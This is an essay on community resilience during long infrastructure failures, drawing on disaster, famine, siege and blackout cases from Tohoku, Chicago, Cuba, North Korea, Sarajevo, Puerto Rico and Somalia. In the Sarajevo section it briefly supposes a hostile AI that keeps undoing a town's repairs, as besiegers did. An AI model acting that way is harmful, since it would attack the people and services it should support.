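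Each extra point on the index went with a death rate 0.26 percentage points lower. Neighbourhoods typically differed by 1.169 points (one standard deviation), which corresponds to a death rate 0.30 percentage points lower. The average death rate was 2.3%, so a neighbourhood with that much more social capital would have lost about 2.0% of its people, or four fewer deaths among 1,364 residents. That benefit is worthwhile but much smaller than readers might expect from Mano's story. The link was strongest in poorer, less educated neighbourhoods, and the height of seawalls had no measurable effect.

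Ye and Aldrich also conclude that social capital protected only people aged 65 and over, but they seem to have mixed their units. They give average death rates of 0.013 for younger people and 4.629 for older people. With an overall rate of 2.3%, these numbers make sense only if the first is a proportion (1.3%) and the second a percentage. Yet they report an age gap of 4.616 percentage points, which is 4.629 minus 0.013. If their analysis also used death rates for younger people that were a hundred times too low, any benefit to younger people would have almost disappeared from the results. The finding about poorer neighbourhoods avoids this problem because it uses total deaths.

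The index is also a rough measure. One neighbourhood had 45 cultural centres per 1,000 people, the rate one hall would give a hamlet of 22 people. Death rates were higher in neighbourhoods where more residents had lived in the same place for five years, although long residence should give people time to get to know each other. Ye and Aldrich acknowledge that a few other studies of the tsunami, including one by Aida and colleagues in 2017, suggest that social capital did not always help.

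### Chicago's heat wave

In July 1995 the temperature in Chicago reached 106°F (41°C), and 739 more people than normal died in a week. To find out why many of them had died alone, the sociologist Eric Klinenberg, in *Heat Wave*, compared two adjoining neighbourhoods, North Lawndale and Little Village. Both had poverty above the city average and similar numbers of older people living alone. *Hot in the City* (Healy, 2005) reports that 19 people died in North Lawndale, or 40 per 100,000, and three in Little Village, or 4 per 100,000.

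Klinenberg credits Little Village's busy streets, where older people felt safe walking to air-conditioned shops. North Lawndale had lost more than half its population and most of its shops, and many older residents were afraid to go out. The American Prospect's *Heat Wave* casts doubt on another explanation, the close families of Little Village's Latino majority, by pointing out that 46% of the older people there were non-Latino whites, a group with a much higher death rate across the city. Riverdale, which was poor and mostly Black, had no heat deaths.

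Healy finds the argument plausible but objects that one matched pair of neighbourhoods is too little evidence for it. Very few people died in a second, milder heat wave a few weeks later, when the neighbourhoods were the same but the city's agencies worked together much better. Government may therefore have mattered as much as street life. During a heat wave in 1999, the city phoned older residents, sent workers door to door and ran free buses to cooling centres. The heat killed 110 people, still a disaster but far fewer deaths than in 1995.

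Christopher Browning and three colleagues tested Klinenberg's idea with data on neighbourhoods across Chicago. Ohio State University's *Heat Waves Kill in Areas Without Businesses to Draw Out Elderly* (2006) reports that more people died in the heat wave where businesses had closed or decayed, a link that did not appear in other Julys. But older people were no safer in neighbourhoods where residents trusted and helped one another. Browning thinks the neighbours would have helped if they had known how dangerous the heat was. Klinenberg told HealthDay, in *Killer Heat Waves Do Discriminate*, that the findings appeared valid.

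Neighbours in a friendly town still need to know who is in danger and that they are responsible for checking on them. In Auburn Gresham, a Chicago neighbourhood that fared better, older people belonged to block clubs and residents knew whom to check on, according to Revitalization. The shops that protected Little Village would help less in a blackout because their air conditioning would stop. A town would need another cool or heated place, and a reason for people to go there, such as a hot meal.

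The same week also shows how people can damage a supply they share. Residents opened more than 3,000 fire hydrants to cool off, and some neighbourhoods lost water pressure. Some people threw bricks and rocks at the crews who came to close the hydrants. Each person had a good reason to want the water, and few could see that using it lowered the pressure elsewhere. A town that rations water should post the tank level every day, so that residents can see how much their restraint has saved.

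### Groups that shut people out

Strong ties within a group can make it more dangerous to outsiders. After the 1923 Tokyo earthquake, neighbourhoods that held more political demonstrations than average regained about 2% more of their population than similar ones that held fewer. But Aldrich told Heinberg that rumours and the same solidarity contributed to mob violence against Korean residents. In the fishing villages of Tamil Nadu, India, caste councils organised recovery for their members after the 2004 tsunami and excluded others. Survivors with ties to charities and to officials beyond the village received about twice as much aid as those who relied only on the government.

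A group can leave its neighbours behind without any hostility. The Vietnamese American residents of Village de L'Est in New Orleans organised their return after Hurricane Katrina through their church, whose leaders drove to shelters in three states to find parishioners. By spring 2007 more than 90% of them had returned, compared with fewer than half of the neighbourhood's African American residents. Differences in housing and money may explain some of the gap. Even so, the neighbourhood's best-organised group would have been a poor guide to how the other residents would fare.

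Local groups tend to overlook the same kinds of people. In *Prepper vs community builder*, Renouf lists renters, migrants, people without cars and people without spare time, among others. Renouf admires the residents of Australia's Northern Rivers, who set up recovery centres and tracked the floodwater during the 2022 floods. But Renouf warns that such efforts can exhaust the same few volunteers and depend on women's unpaid work.

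### Would people keep sharing through months of hunger?

People in a short disaster can be generous with little risk to themselves, because they expect the shops to reopen. Famine is a harder test of generosity. The anthropologist Robert Dirks reviewed the evidence in *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980) and described three stages of response. Thomas, Paine and Brenton later combined his account with another review and renamed the stages exploration, retrenchment and exhaustion.

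| Stage | Sharing | Food stores | Order and leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Rises above normal, and people revive old ties | Households start to stockpile | People look to leaders for solutions, and riots are most likely |
| Retrenchment | Shrinks to close relatives and the household, leaving out the poor, the old and the chronically ill | Stockpiling becomes secret | Theft and violence increase, and people may replace their leaders |
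| Exhaustion | Becomes unequal even within the household | Individuals hoard | Some families abandon children or old people, and leaders lose their role |

Some sharing often continues even in the last stage of a famine. But people who are old or ill, like most of those whom neighbours rescued in Tohoku, are among the first to lose their share.

Sharing works best when households run short at different times. A farmer whose crop fails can borrow from a cousin whose crop succeeded and repay the loan another year. If every household runs short in the same month, nobody has much to lend. Thomas and colleagues therefore expect sharing to become less effective as a shortage spreads. For the same reason, a year-long global loss of infrastructure would strain sharing more than a regional outage would.

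In a hypothetical town, half the residents have 10 days of food at home and the other half have 50. If nobody shares, half the town runs out on day 10. If everyone pools their food, it lasts 30 days. If a tenth of the residents each hide 50 days of food and still collect the common ration, the pool lasts 25 days, and if a quarter do so, it lasts 17 and a half. The town can survive some cheating without searching every home, but not a belief that everyone cheats, because each new hoarder makes the shared food run out sooner and gives the next household a reason to hoard.

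The famine evidence may underestimate how much people in a modern town would help each other. Much of it comes from poor farming communities, some of which had already lost their older protections. In nineteenth-century Hausaland, now northern Nigeria, villages had gift exchange, communal work groups and help from the rich, and the state kept central granaries. Many of these protections had weakened or vanished by the 1970s. A town with a trusted council, a written list of residents and a few guarded warehouses might keep sharing for longer. Sieges and national crises are a more direct test of that. Such a town might also do worse, since many of its residents have never depended on a neighbour for food.

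Dirks's stages have no fixed dates, so a planner can't use them to predict when sharing will fail, but their order is still useful. A town should count its food and agree on a ration in the first days, while people are still generous and haven't begun to hide what they have. It should also stop hungry families from selling what they will need later. In Hausaland, poor farmers sold livestock and land at low prices to richer neighbours, which left them with less to live on in the next shortage.

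Steffen argues in *Is Community an Answer to Brittleness?* that neighbours are often the real first responders but can't replace hospitals, roads and government. In his experience, the most self-sufficient rural people are often the first to acknowledge this.

### How to assess a real community

Many governments and researchers score communities' resilience by combining dozens of figures, such as income, schooling and the number of civic groups. *A value-focused thinking approach to measure community resilience* (Suresh, Akbari and MacKenzie, 2024) reviewed tests of these scores against real disasters and found mixed results. Standard scores predicted how well places recovered from Katrina, but the effects were very small. Another test compared several indices with property damage, deaths and disaster declarations, and none predicted all three.

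Single indicators have sometimes done better, though each one predicted a particular outcome in a particular place.

| Indicator | Where researchers tested it | What they found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halls, public facilities and nonprofits per 1,000 people | Tohoku, 2011 | Slightly fewer deaths, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods | One hall gives a hamlet a very high score |
| Voter turnout and demonstrations | Tokyo, 1923 | Faster population recovery | The city also had mob violence against Koreans |
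| Attendance at weddings and funerals | Tamil Nadu, 2004 | More recovery aid | Village councils excluded outsiders |
| Healthy local businesses | Chicago, 1995 | Fewer heat deaths | Shops lose their cooling in a blackout |
| Trust and mutual help among neighbours | Chicago, 1995 | No fewer heat deaths | Neighbours may not have known who was in danger |

Suresh and colleagues recommend that communities measure the outcomes they care about instead of their general characteristics. A town can do this by holding a drill, starting with a list of residents who would need a visit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the people most at risk in Chicago lived alone, did not go out every day, were ill or bedridden, or lacked transport, nearby friends or air conditioning. For a blackout, the town would add anyone who depends on electric medical equipment. It should keep the list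 on paper and limit who can see it, because a burglar could also use it.

Suppose a town of 20,000 has 900 people on its list and each visit takes 20 minutes, including the walk. The visits would take 300 hours, so 50 visitors could finish in six hours, about when the mobile masts might fail. The town can ask its volunteers to try this without phones on an ordinary Saturday, then count how many of the 900 they reached. If they reached 850 people in one district and almost nobody in another, the town would learn more from that than from a survey of trust.

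The organisers should then look at who did the visiting. If all 50 volunteers came from two churches and a sports club, the town has good bonding ties but perhaps few others. The organisers can compare the volunteers with the residents by language, age, street and whether they rent or own. They can also ask whether groups that rarely mix have ever shared something they would mind losing, such as a van, a kitchen or the key to a storeroom, since this takes much more trust than a joint statement of goodwill. To check linking ties, they can find out whether each group knows the name of someone at the council, the clinic and the water company, and whether that person would recognise the caller.

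A drill tests only whether people will help for one day. Daily visits for three months would take 300 hours of work a day. Fifty volunteers would each have to give six hours a day, which they could not do while also digging gardens and carrying water. With 300 volunteers, each would have to give one hour a day. Three hundred people is 1.5% of the town, but it may be many more than turned up for the drill on Saturday.

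## Learn from places that lost services for months or years

A town can't rehearse a winter without deliveries the way it can rehearse a day of checking on neighbours. The table compares five places that went without fuel, power or trade for months or years. Cuba has two rows because it has had two such crises.

| Case | What failed, and for how long | What people produced locally | Who shared out food | What came from outside |
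|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1990s | Soviet fuel and trade; worst from 1991 to 1994 | Sugar, root crops, some rice and beans, garden vegetables | The state, through a ration book for everyone | Reduced imports, tourists' dollars, money from relatives |
| Cuba, 2024–26 | Grid and fuel; unresolved in December 2026 | Root crops and vegetables, 40% of its fuel | Mainly markets, with a small ration for some | Private imports, money from relatives, UN aid |
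| North Korea, 1990s | Cheap fuel and grain, then the ration; worst from about 1994 to 1998 | Rice and corn, with falling harvests | The state, then informal markets | Food aid, Chinese grain, smuggled goods |
| Russia, 1990s | Central planning and the value of wages; most of a decade | Nearly all its potatoes, most of its grain | Markets, employers and relatives | Meat, grain and some food aid |
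| Sarajevo, 1992–96 | Power, gas, water and road access; nearly four years | A few vegetables | The UN, the city and smugglers | Nearly all its food |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | The whole grid; up to 11 months | Perhaps 15% of its food | Shops, charities, local and federal government | Most food, all fuel, many repair crews |

### Did urban gardens feed Cuba?

Until 1990 the Soviet Union bought Cuban sugar at high prices and supplied oil, grain and fertiliser in return. When that trade ended, Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters in four years. Farmers went back to using oxen instead of tractors. In Havana, residents planted vegetables in vacant lots, often in raised beds of compost known as *organopónicos*. According to popular accounts, these gardens came to supply up to 90% of the city's fresh fruit and vegetables.

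Even if Cuba's urban gardens had fully met their target, they would have supplied only about 4% of the calories Cubans ate in 1993. The target was 300 grams of vegetables per person a day, which provides about 75 kilocalories at 25 kilocalories per 100 grams. *Impact of Energy Intake, Physical Activity, and Population-wide Weight Loss* (Franco, Orduñez and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average Cuban's intake fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. Most of the other calories came from rice, beans, sugar, root crops and oil, which Cuba grew on large farms or imported.

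The timing doesn't fit either. Hunger was worst in 1993, when the garden programme had barely begun. Food supplies improved after the government legalised US dollars that year, turned state farms into cooperatives, and let farmers sell their surplus at market prices from 1994. Dollars from tourists and relatives abroad paid for imports.

The gardens were still worth having because vegetables provide some of the nutrients that a diet of rice and sugar lacks. In the early 1990s, more than 50,000 Cubans developed nerve damage that weakened their sight or their legs, and doctors linked it mainly to a diet short of B vitamins. A town could plant gardens for the nutrients, but it would still need to get nearly all its calories elsewhere.

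### Russian potatoes

Russian household plots produced many more calories than Havana's gardens because Russians planted potatoes. By the late 1990s, households grew about nine-tenths of the country's potatoes and three-quarters of its vegetables on a small share of its farmland. A standard Soviet allotment of 600 square metres, planted entirely with potatoes, would produce 600 kilograms at the typical Russian yield in those years of ten tonnes per hectare. That would provide enough calories for one person for about seven months.

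But potatoes supplied only about a tenth of the calories in a normal diet. The average Russian ate around 120 kilograms a year, or 250 kilocalories a day. Bread and other grain products supplied about four times as many calories, and nearly all the grain grew on large former state and collective farms that still had machinery. Many rural households also fed their animals on grain from those farms, some of it stolen. If the large farms had stopped, the household plots would also have produced much less meat and milk.

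The plots also helped the poor less than many accounts suggest. *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (Clarke, Varshavskaya and colleagues, 2000) used household surveys and found that the poorest city families were less likely than others to grow their own food. A family needed land, a way to reach it, and money for seed and tools. A town that counts on its gardens should check who holds them, because the families shortest of food may have no land.

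Russia's collapse was also mild compared with the other cases. Most homes kept their electricity and heating, and trains still carried grain between regions.

### Cuba's second crisis

Cuba's whole grid failed in October 2024 and has failed many times since. Its power plants are old, and fuel became much scarcer after January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied the island with oil. Cuba produces only 40% of the fuel it needs (Rodriguez, *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks*, 2026). By July public transport had largely stopped, and officials had cancelled tens of thousands of operations. The national grid had collapsed eight times that year by mid-October (The Rio Times, *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained*, 2026). Later that month a line fault cut off two eastern provinces when the country was already short more than 1,700 megawatts (The Rio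 Times, *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces*, 2026).

Cuban farmers have again gone back to oxen. AFP's *Del tractor al buey* (2026) describes outages of up to 70 hours and a diesel price of more than $3 a litre, about half the average monthly state wage. In Artemisa, the main farming area that supplies Havana, AFP met farmers who had replaced profitable crops with cassava, a starchy root, to feed more people. Other farmers are giving up. 14ymedio's *Los guajiros cubanos intentan vender tierras a precio de remate* (2026) reports that dozens of owners have advertised their farms online because they have no fuel for irrigation, tractors or deliveries.

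Farmland near a city doesn't help much if nobody can afford to move the harvest. An ear of corn that costs 30 pesos at the farm sells for 200 to 250 in Havana. *Widespread Hunger in Cuba* (Gomez, 2026) attributes the difference to transport, which would make transport 85% to 88% of the price. *Cuba's Food System Faces Collapse* (Hernandez, 2026) explains that horse carts and modified bicycles now do some of the work of lorries. They are slow, but they would be useful in a town without fuel, and few towns in rich countries have any working horses.

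After more than 30 years of urban gardening, Cuba imports about 80% of its food, according to BBC Mundo's *Por qué Cuba no produce suficiente comida y depende del exterior*. This figure is a poor guide to how much Cubans could eat without imports, because an import share by cost can differ greatly from one by calories. Chicken, for example, costs more per calorie than rice. Still, 80% is hard to reconcile with the idea that gardens made the island self-sufficient. BBC Mundo attributes the reliance on imports to the long dependence on sugar, failed state planning and US sanctions.

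### A country with farms can starve

North Korea lost its cheap Soviet oil at about the same time as Cuba, and far more of its people died. Less than a fifth of the country is suitable for crops, so farmers relied on factory-made fertiliser, tractors and electric irrigation pumps. These are among the inputs that Moersdorf and colleagues removed in their model. Harvests were already falling when China reduced its grain exports in 1994 and floods destroyed crops and stored grain in 1995 and 1996.

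The industrial cities of the northeast suffered most. They had little farmland, and their residents depended on a state ration that shrank and then often stopped. Farm families were usually safer because they could hide grain, but the state allowed them plots of only about 100 square metres. Boyd and Wilson's figure for New Zealand is 292 square metres of peas to feed one person, so even at those yields such a plot would supply only about a third of one person's food.

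Foreign food aid to North Korea began in 1995 and at its peak reached perhaps a third of the population. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) argues that the government bought less food abroad as the aid arrived, using the aid to save foreign currency, and that it could have prevented much of the famine by maintaining its imports. A council could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it stopped looking for flour because a charity had promised some.

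### Cities that lived on outside food

Bosnian Serb forces besieged Sarajevo from April 1992 to February 1996. They controlled the roads and many of the lines and pipes that supplied power, gas and water. People grew vegetables on balconies and in parks, and burned the trees. Residents lost a lot of weight, but there was no mass starvation because aircraft, lorries and smugglers kept bringing food.

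From July 1992 to January 1996, the UN refugee agency's airlift delivered about 160,000 tonnes of goods to Sarajevo. For around 350,000 residents, that is 355 grams each a day, or about 1,240 kilocalories if all of it had been flour. The airlift supplied less food than that, because the aircraft also carried medicine and equipment and some of the cargo went to Serb-held areas. More supplies came by road convoy and through a tunnel about 800 metres long, which the Bosnian army dug under the airport in 1993 and used to move food, fuel, weapons and people.

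The besiegers of Sarajevo could undo each repair, as a hostile AI or a returning gang could. Engineers sometimes needed a ceasefire to reach a damaged line, and the besiegers could cut it again when talks failed. But the besiegers also wanted such things as money, fuel and political concessions. Peter Andreas's *Blue Helmets and Black Markets* (2008) describes how people on both sides traded across the front line. A town could not assume that a hostile AI would want anything the town could offer.

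Local farms mattered even less to Puerto Rico's survival. Hurricane Maria destroyed the island's grid and most of its crops on 20 September 2017, but Puerto Rico already imported about 85% of its food, and ships returned within days. Distributing food was harder. Thousands of containers sat at the port of San Juan because drivers had no diesel or phone signal, or could not get past blocked roads. Many poorer residents received food benefits on cards that shop terminals could not read without electricity.

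*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage between the storm and the end of the year. Survivors linked about a third of the deaths they reported to delayed or interrupted medical care. The people who died this way could not get medicine, run breathing equipment or reach a doctor, and more local farmland would not have helped them.

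### How researchers counted the dead

Puerto Rico's official death toll from Hurricane Maria stood at 64 for most of a year, although thousands of people had probably died. Officials counted only deaths that doctors or investigators had formally linked to the storm. Researchers who estimated excess deaths got very different results depending on their methods.

Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018) compared registered deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria with those in the same months of earlier years and estimated 1,139 extra deaths by the end of December. Kishore and colleagues visited 3,299 randomly chosen households, asked who had died, and estimated 4,645 extra deaths for the same period, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is so wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, and each one represented more than a hundred across the island.

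A team at George Washington University, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018), worked from death certificates and allowed for the many residents who had left. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so if 8% of people leave and the number of deaths stays the same, the death rate has risen by almost 9%. The team estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018 (2,658 to 3,290), and Puerto Rico's government adopted that number. The risk of death stayed high longest in the poorest municipalities and among older men.

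Estimates of famine deaths in North Korea range from 220,000 to more than three million. The lowest came from a North Korean official in 2001, without a published method. The highest came from interviews with people who had fled to China. Robinson, Lee and colleagues (1999), in *Mortality in North Korean migrant households*, interviewed 440 of them, mostly about households in one northeastern province, and found about 43 deaths per 1,000 people a year from 1995 to 1997. If that rate had applied to all 21 million North Koreans, about 2.7 million would have died in three years, including people who would have died without the famine. The national rate was almost certainly lower, because the province was among the worst affected and people had more reason to flee if their relatives were dying.

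Population models give lower totals. Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, estimated 600,000 to one million famine deaths between 1995 and 2000. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) compared North Korea's 1993 and 2008 censuses and estimated 240,000 to 420,000 excess deaths from 1993 to 2000. Their method covers the whole country, but it relies on the government's own censuses. The true toll was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and a confident claim of three million goes well beyond the evidence.

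In Sarajevo, organisers of a 2012 memorial set out 11,541 red chairs, one for each person on a list of those killed. The Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo, which checked names against records and testimony, counted 13,952 dead, including soldiers from both sides. Such lists, like official counts after a blackout, largely leave out patients who died because the hospital was cold or had run out of drugs.

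Russia had many more deaths than any of the other places, but few were from hunger. *Russian mortality trends for 1991–2001* (Men, Brennan and colleagues, 2003) applied 1991 death rates to each later year and concluded that 2.5 to 3 million extra people had died in middle age by 2001. Alcohol, heart disease and violence explain much of the increase. The total depends on 1991 being a fair baseline, but Russian death rates had been unusually low in the late 1980s during an anti-alcohol campaign.

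No comparable total exists for Cuba in the 1990s. For the present crisis, El Pingüino's *La OMS advierte que la esperanza de vida en Cuba cayó* (2026) cites figures from the head of the World Health Organization showing that life expectancy fell from 78.8 to 74.4 years between 2020 and 2025, while infant deaths rose from 4 to 9.9 per 1,000 births. Cuba's health ministry put the infant death rate for 2024 at 7.1, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba’s Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000* (2026). These changes came before the fuel cutoff of January 2026, so the cutoff can't have caused them, and its effects will appear only in later figures.

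### Who ate

Cuba's economic crisis in the 1990s shows how much rationing can change who suffers. The government had issued a ration book to every household since 1962, and during the crisis it gave women and children priority for scarce goods such as milk. Garfield and Santana (1997), in *The Impact of the Economic Crisis and the US Embargo on Health in Cuba*, found that mortality among women and children stayed low and that adult men and older people bore much of the harm. Official infant mortality fell from 11.1 per 1,000 in 1989 to 9.4 in 1993. Some researchers suspect that Cuban doctors record some newborn deaths as stillbirths, which would make the official rate too low, but this would explain the fall only if the practice had become more common.

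Cuba's ration protected people only while the state had food to supply. Pradas (2026), in *Cuba limita racionada y subsidiada libreta de alimentos a los más vulnerables*, reports that almost all of the country's 12,000 ration shops have closed or gone to private tenants, and that the government has kept 1,913 for vulnerable people. A 63-year-old builder in Havana told Pradas he had received no rice, sugar, coffee or beans for months. The country once spent about $2 billion a year on food imports for the ration, according to ABC News' *Charity-run kitchens in Havana feed a growing number of Cubans* (2026).

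The Cuban government has promised more than 880,000 people, about 9% of the population, a replacement monthly ration of five pounds of rice and one pound each of sugar and grains (Ramos, 2026, *Cuban Government Pledges Monthly Food Rations to Over 880,000 Vulnerable Citizens*). If the grains are beans, the ration provides about 380 kilocalories a day, less than a fifth of what a person needs.

A ration for the vulnerable also requires someone to decide who is vulnerable. Social workers, local delegates and health staff went door to door to draw up Cuba's list. A mother of three told Pradas that she had falsely claimed to be raising her children alone, because otherwise the family could not eat. When food runs short, a list like this gives honest people a reason to lie and can make their neighbours resent them. A ration for everyone avoids most of that, but leaves less food for those who need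 it most. A town could give everyone the same basic ration and add extra only for conditions that a nurse can confirm, such as pregnancy or diabetes.

Where food isn't rationed, people eat only what they can afford. A carton of eggs in Havana costs 3,200 pesos, as much as the monthly pension one retired couple lives on. Cuba capped food prices, but Pradas writes that the caps failed, and the government has dropped them. A cap can backfire by keeping food out of legal markets. If the corn that costs 30 pesos at the farm costs at least 170 more to move to Havana, sellers couldn't legally recover their costs there under a cap of 100. A council that wants cheaper corn would do better to give the carrier diesel.

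Charities and aid agencies have filled a little of the gap. One church project in Havana feeds 70 people, and its volunteers find it hardest to turn hungry people away. Its coordinator told Pradas (2026), in *El hambre en Cuba alcanza niveles preocupantes*, that small groups could offer only very limited solutions. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, has approved $116 million for Cuba up to 2030, according to Diario de Cuba's *Para una Cuba con hambre, el PMA aprueba un plan* (2026). That is less than $30 million a year, or about 1.5% of the state's old import bill.

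A government that controls all the food can also decide who lives. North Korea supplied soldiers, officials and the capital first, and its travel permits made it harder for hungry families to reach food. In 1996 it cut the grain that farm families could keep each year from 167 to 107 kilograms per person. Many farmers responded by hiding part of the harvest, so the cities got less. The informal markets that grew as the ration failed saved many people who had something to sell, but did little for those who had nothing.

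Some of the men who defended Sarajevo also robbed its residents. The Bosnian government had almost no army when the siege began, so it relied partly on gang leaders and their followers. Two commanders went on to extort money and force residents to dig trenches at the front. Because the government needed their fighters, it waited a year and a half, until October 1993, to send police and soldiers against them. One of the two died after his capture. A town that lets armed volunteers protect its warehouse should decide in the first week who can dismiss them.

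### What replaces a state that fails?

Somalia's government fell in January 1991, and famine followed within a year. It struck hardest in one of the country's best farming areas, between the Juba and Shabelle rivers. Militias crossed the area several times and took the grain that farmers had stored in underground pits. Most of the farmers belonged to groups with few weapons. *Lives Lost, Lives Saved* (Hansch and colleagues, 1994) estimated 202,000 to 238,000 famine deaths from local surveys and uncertain population figures. These farmers had been more self-sufficient than almost any town in a rich country, and their grain stores made them a target.

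Other groups then took over parts of the state's work. Clan elders settled disputes through customary law, under which a killer's relatives pay compensation to the victim's. Traders hired guards for their lorries, Islamic courts punished thieves, and money-transfer firms brought in cash from Somalis abroad. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare in the last years of the old government and in 2000 to 2005, and found that 14 had improved.

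Leeson's comparison sets a low standard, because the old government was bombing its own cities in the late 1980s. Money from abroad and better medicine might have improved many of those measures under any government. The comparison also stops before the famine of 2010 to 2012. Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated that it killed about 258,000 people, many of them in areas where the armed group al-Shabaab had banned major aid agencies. A society without a state may manage in ordinary years but have nobody to organise food or let in aid in a very bad year.

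Somaliland, in the northwest, declared independence in May 1991 and went unrecognised for more than three decades. Its main city was in ruins, and its militias fought one another in 1992 and again from 1994. But its clan elders held long peace conferences. In the town of Borama in 1993, 150 elders met for about four months and agreed on a government that divided power among the clans and gave elders their own chamber. Traders lent the government money, and taxes on livestock exports through the port of Berbera helped pay former fighters to serve as soldiers and police.

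Nicholas Eubank argues in *Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* (2012) that Somaliland benefited from its lack of international recognition. Its leaders could get little foreign aid, so they had to bargain with the people whose taxes they needed. Sarah Phillips, in *When There Was No Aid* (2020), puts more weight on a widely shared fear that war would return. Whichever explanation is right, Somaliland also had other advantages. Most of its people belong to one large family of clans, its elders had kept much of their authority under British rule, and buyers in Arabia wanted its sheep.

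The Borama meeting took longer than most towns' food would last, so a town whose government had failed could not start by creating a new authority. It would need people whom rival groups already trusted, and it could identify them now. They might be a retired judge, a head teacher, or the imam and the priest together. If the council lost control, they could call the first meeting before supplies ran out.

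### What these cases can't show

All these places could still get supplies through aid, trade or smuggling from places with working infrastructure, and many people could leave. About 35,000 Cubans left on rafts in 1994, and Puerto Rico's population fell by almost 4% in the year after Maria. These cases are therefore most like a national outage that lasts months. If services failed worldwide for a year, a city like Sarajevo would have no airlift, and the vegetables grown on its balconies would feed almost nobody.

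Writers also tend to choose cases by how they ended. People who favour urban farming write about Havana in the late 1990s, and far fewer mention the hunger of 1993 or 2026. Suppose that 200 towns lose their trade, 100 of them plant gardens, and 30 in each group avoid famine. Someone who visits only the 30 successful towns with gardens could conclude that gardens saved them, although gardens made no difference. They would have to count the other 170 towns to discover this, and nobody has a list of comparable towns for real collapses. Choosing cases that ended in disaster misleads in the same way, because rationing that works attracts less attention than rationing that fails.

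Even a fair choice of cases would leave too many possible explanations. Cuba and North Korea were both one-party states with a national ration, and both lost Soviet trade at about the same time. Only North Korea had a mass famine, but it also had colder winters, floods, a much larger army and fewer tourists, and it let fewer people leave. With only two countries and at least five differences between them, nobody can work out how much each difference mattered.

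A single case can still disprove a general rule. The Somali farmers show that a full grain store is not enough to keep people safe, and Sarajevo shows that a city without farmland need not starve within months. Neither case shows how often such things happen. A planner can use them to find questions for a particular town, such as who would guard its grain or which road a convoy would take, but not to calculate its chance of survival.

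## Compare towns, cities, homesteads and islands

A planner can compare communities on food, water, health care, cooperation, defence and dependence on outside goods, even without estimates of their odds of survival. Dense cities, mid-sized towns among farms, remote homesteads, Amish settlements and island nations differ greatly on these measures.

### A dense city

A dense city's advantages are greatest in the first weeks of a failure. It has most of its region's hospitals, warehouses and repair crews, and many residents can reach them on foot. One convoy of lorries can also supply many people there.

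Cities are weakest on food because they have so little open ground. Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate that the world needs 662 million hectares to grow its cereals, about ten times the area of all its cities. Even if city residents cleared every street and building to plant wheat, most of their bread would still have to come from the countryside.

Nerima, a Tokyo ward of about 720,000 people, is a favourable test because it has more farmland than any of the other 22 wards. Sioen, Sekiyama and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Disaster Food and Nutrition from Urban Agriculture*, took the output of its 180 hectares of professional farms from a government survey. They used city records and satellite images to locate another 15 hectares of hobby plots, and estimated their harvest from yields on five sample plots of each type.

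Together the farms and plots grew 5,660 tonnes of vegetables a year, or 6.18% of the amount that Japan's health ministry recommends for the ward's residents. They supplied an average of 2.86% of the residents' needs for nine nutrients, such as vitamin C and calcium. The average fell to 0.21% in spring, when growers had picked the winter vegetables and were still planting the next ones.

These percentages cover vegetables and nutrients, but the share of calories is far smaller. At 25 kilocalories per 100 grams, the whole harvest would give each resident about five kilocalories a day. If growers planted all 195 hectares with peas and matched the yields Boyd and Wilson used for Palmerston North, they could feed about 6,700 people, less than 1% of the ward's residents.

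Sioen and colleagues also value the farms because their vegetables could supplement emergency food. A month after the 2011 earthquake, many survivors in Tohoku were still living mainly on starchy emergency food, and a survey in one city's shelters linked the lack of fibre to stomach and bowel trouble. If Nerima gave its vegetables only to evacuated children and people aged 50 or over, the harvest would meet about 23% of their needs for the nine nutrients. The ward's farmers also join an annual disaster drill, where residents meet them and eat soup made from their crops.

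Estimates for Sydney are much higher. McDougall and colleagues (2020), in *Urban agriculture could provide 15% of food supply to Sydney, Australia*, combined yields from 13 gardens with maps of the city's land. If residents planted street verges, vacant land and a quarter of their yards, they could grow about 15% of the city's food. If they planted three-quarters of their yards instead, they could supply all the calories for 901,966 people, or 33.8% of the population.

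Boyd and Wilson object that the study probably overcounted the land, because it treated everything on a plot except the house as yard. Planting three-quarters of the yards instead of a quarter adds 19 percentage points, which implies that yards supply about 28.5 points of the higher total, and verges and vacant land about 5.5. In Palmerston North, only about 28% of the average plot outside a 200-square-metre house was open soil. If Sydney's yards were similar, a rough correction would reduce their contribution to about 8 points and the total to 13.5%. Crops that produce more calories could make up some of the difference, since the study used what gardeners actually grew.

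Labour may be an even tighter limit. *The Productivity and Ecology of Urban Agriculture* (McDougall, 2019) found that Sydney's gardeners got nearly twice as much from each square metre as typical rural fruit and vegetable farms, but with a great deal of work. If every resident gardened as much as a typical amateur, they would supply only about a tenth of the labour needed, even in the 15% scenario. In a collapse, many people would have no other job, so someone who used to garden for two hours a week might manage 20. A small professional workforce could do the same work, but it would need access to private gardens, and someone would have to decide who owned the harvest.

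Sydney is also losing the farms at its edge. The Institute for Sustainable Futures at the University of Technology Sydney estimated that urban development could remove about 60% of the city's food production and 90% of its vegetable production by 2031. Those farms would be much easier to use in an emergency than thousands of separate back gardens.

### A mid-sized town among farms

A mid-sized town has farmland close enough to reach by cart, and usually a clinic, some workshops and enough people to share the work. Palmerston North could fill its calorie gap from a narrow ring of fields, at least while it still had power and water. Houses in such towns also tend to have larger gardens. One earlier study that Boyd and Wilson list found that house plots could supply 66% of the fruit and vegetables people need in San Francisco and 190% in nearby Dublin, a suburban city.

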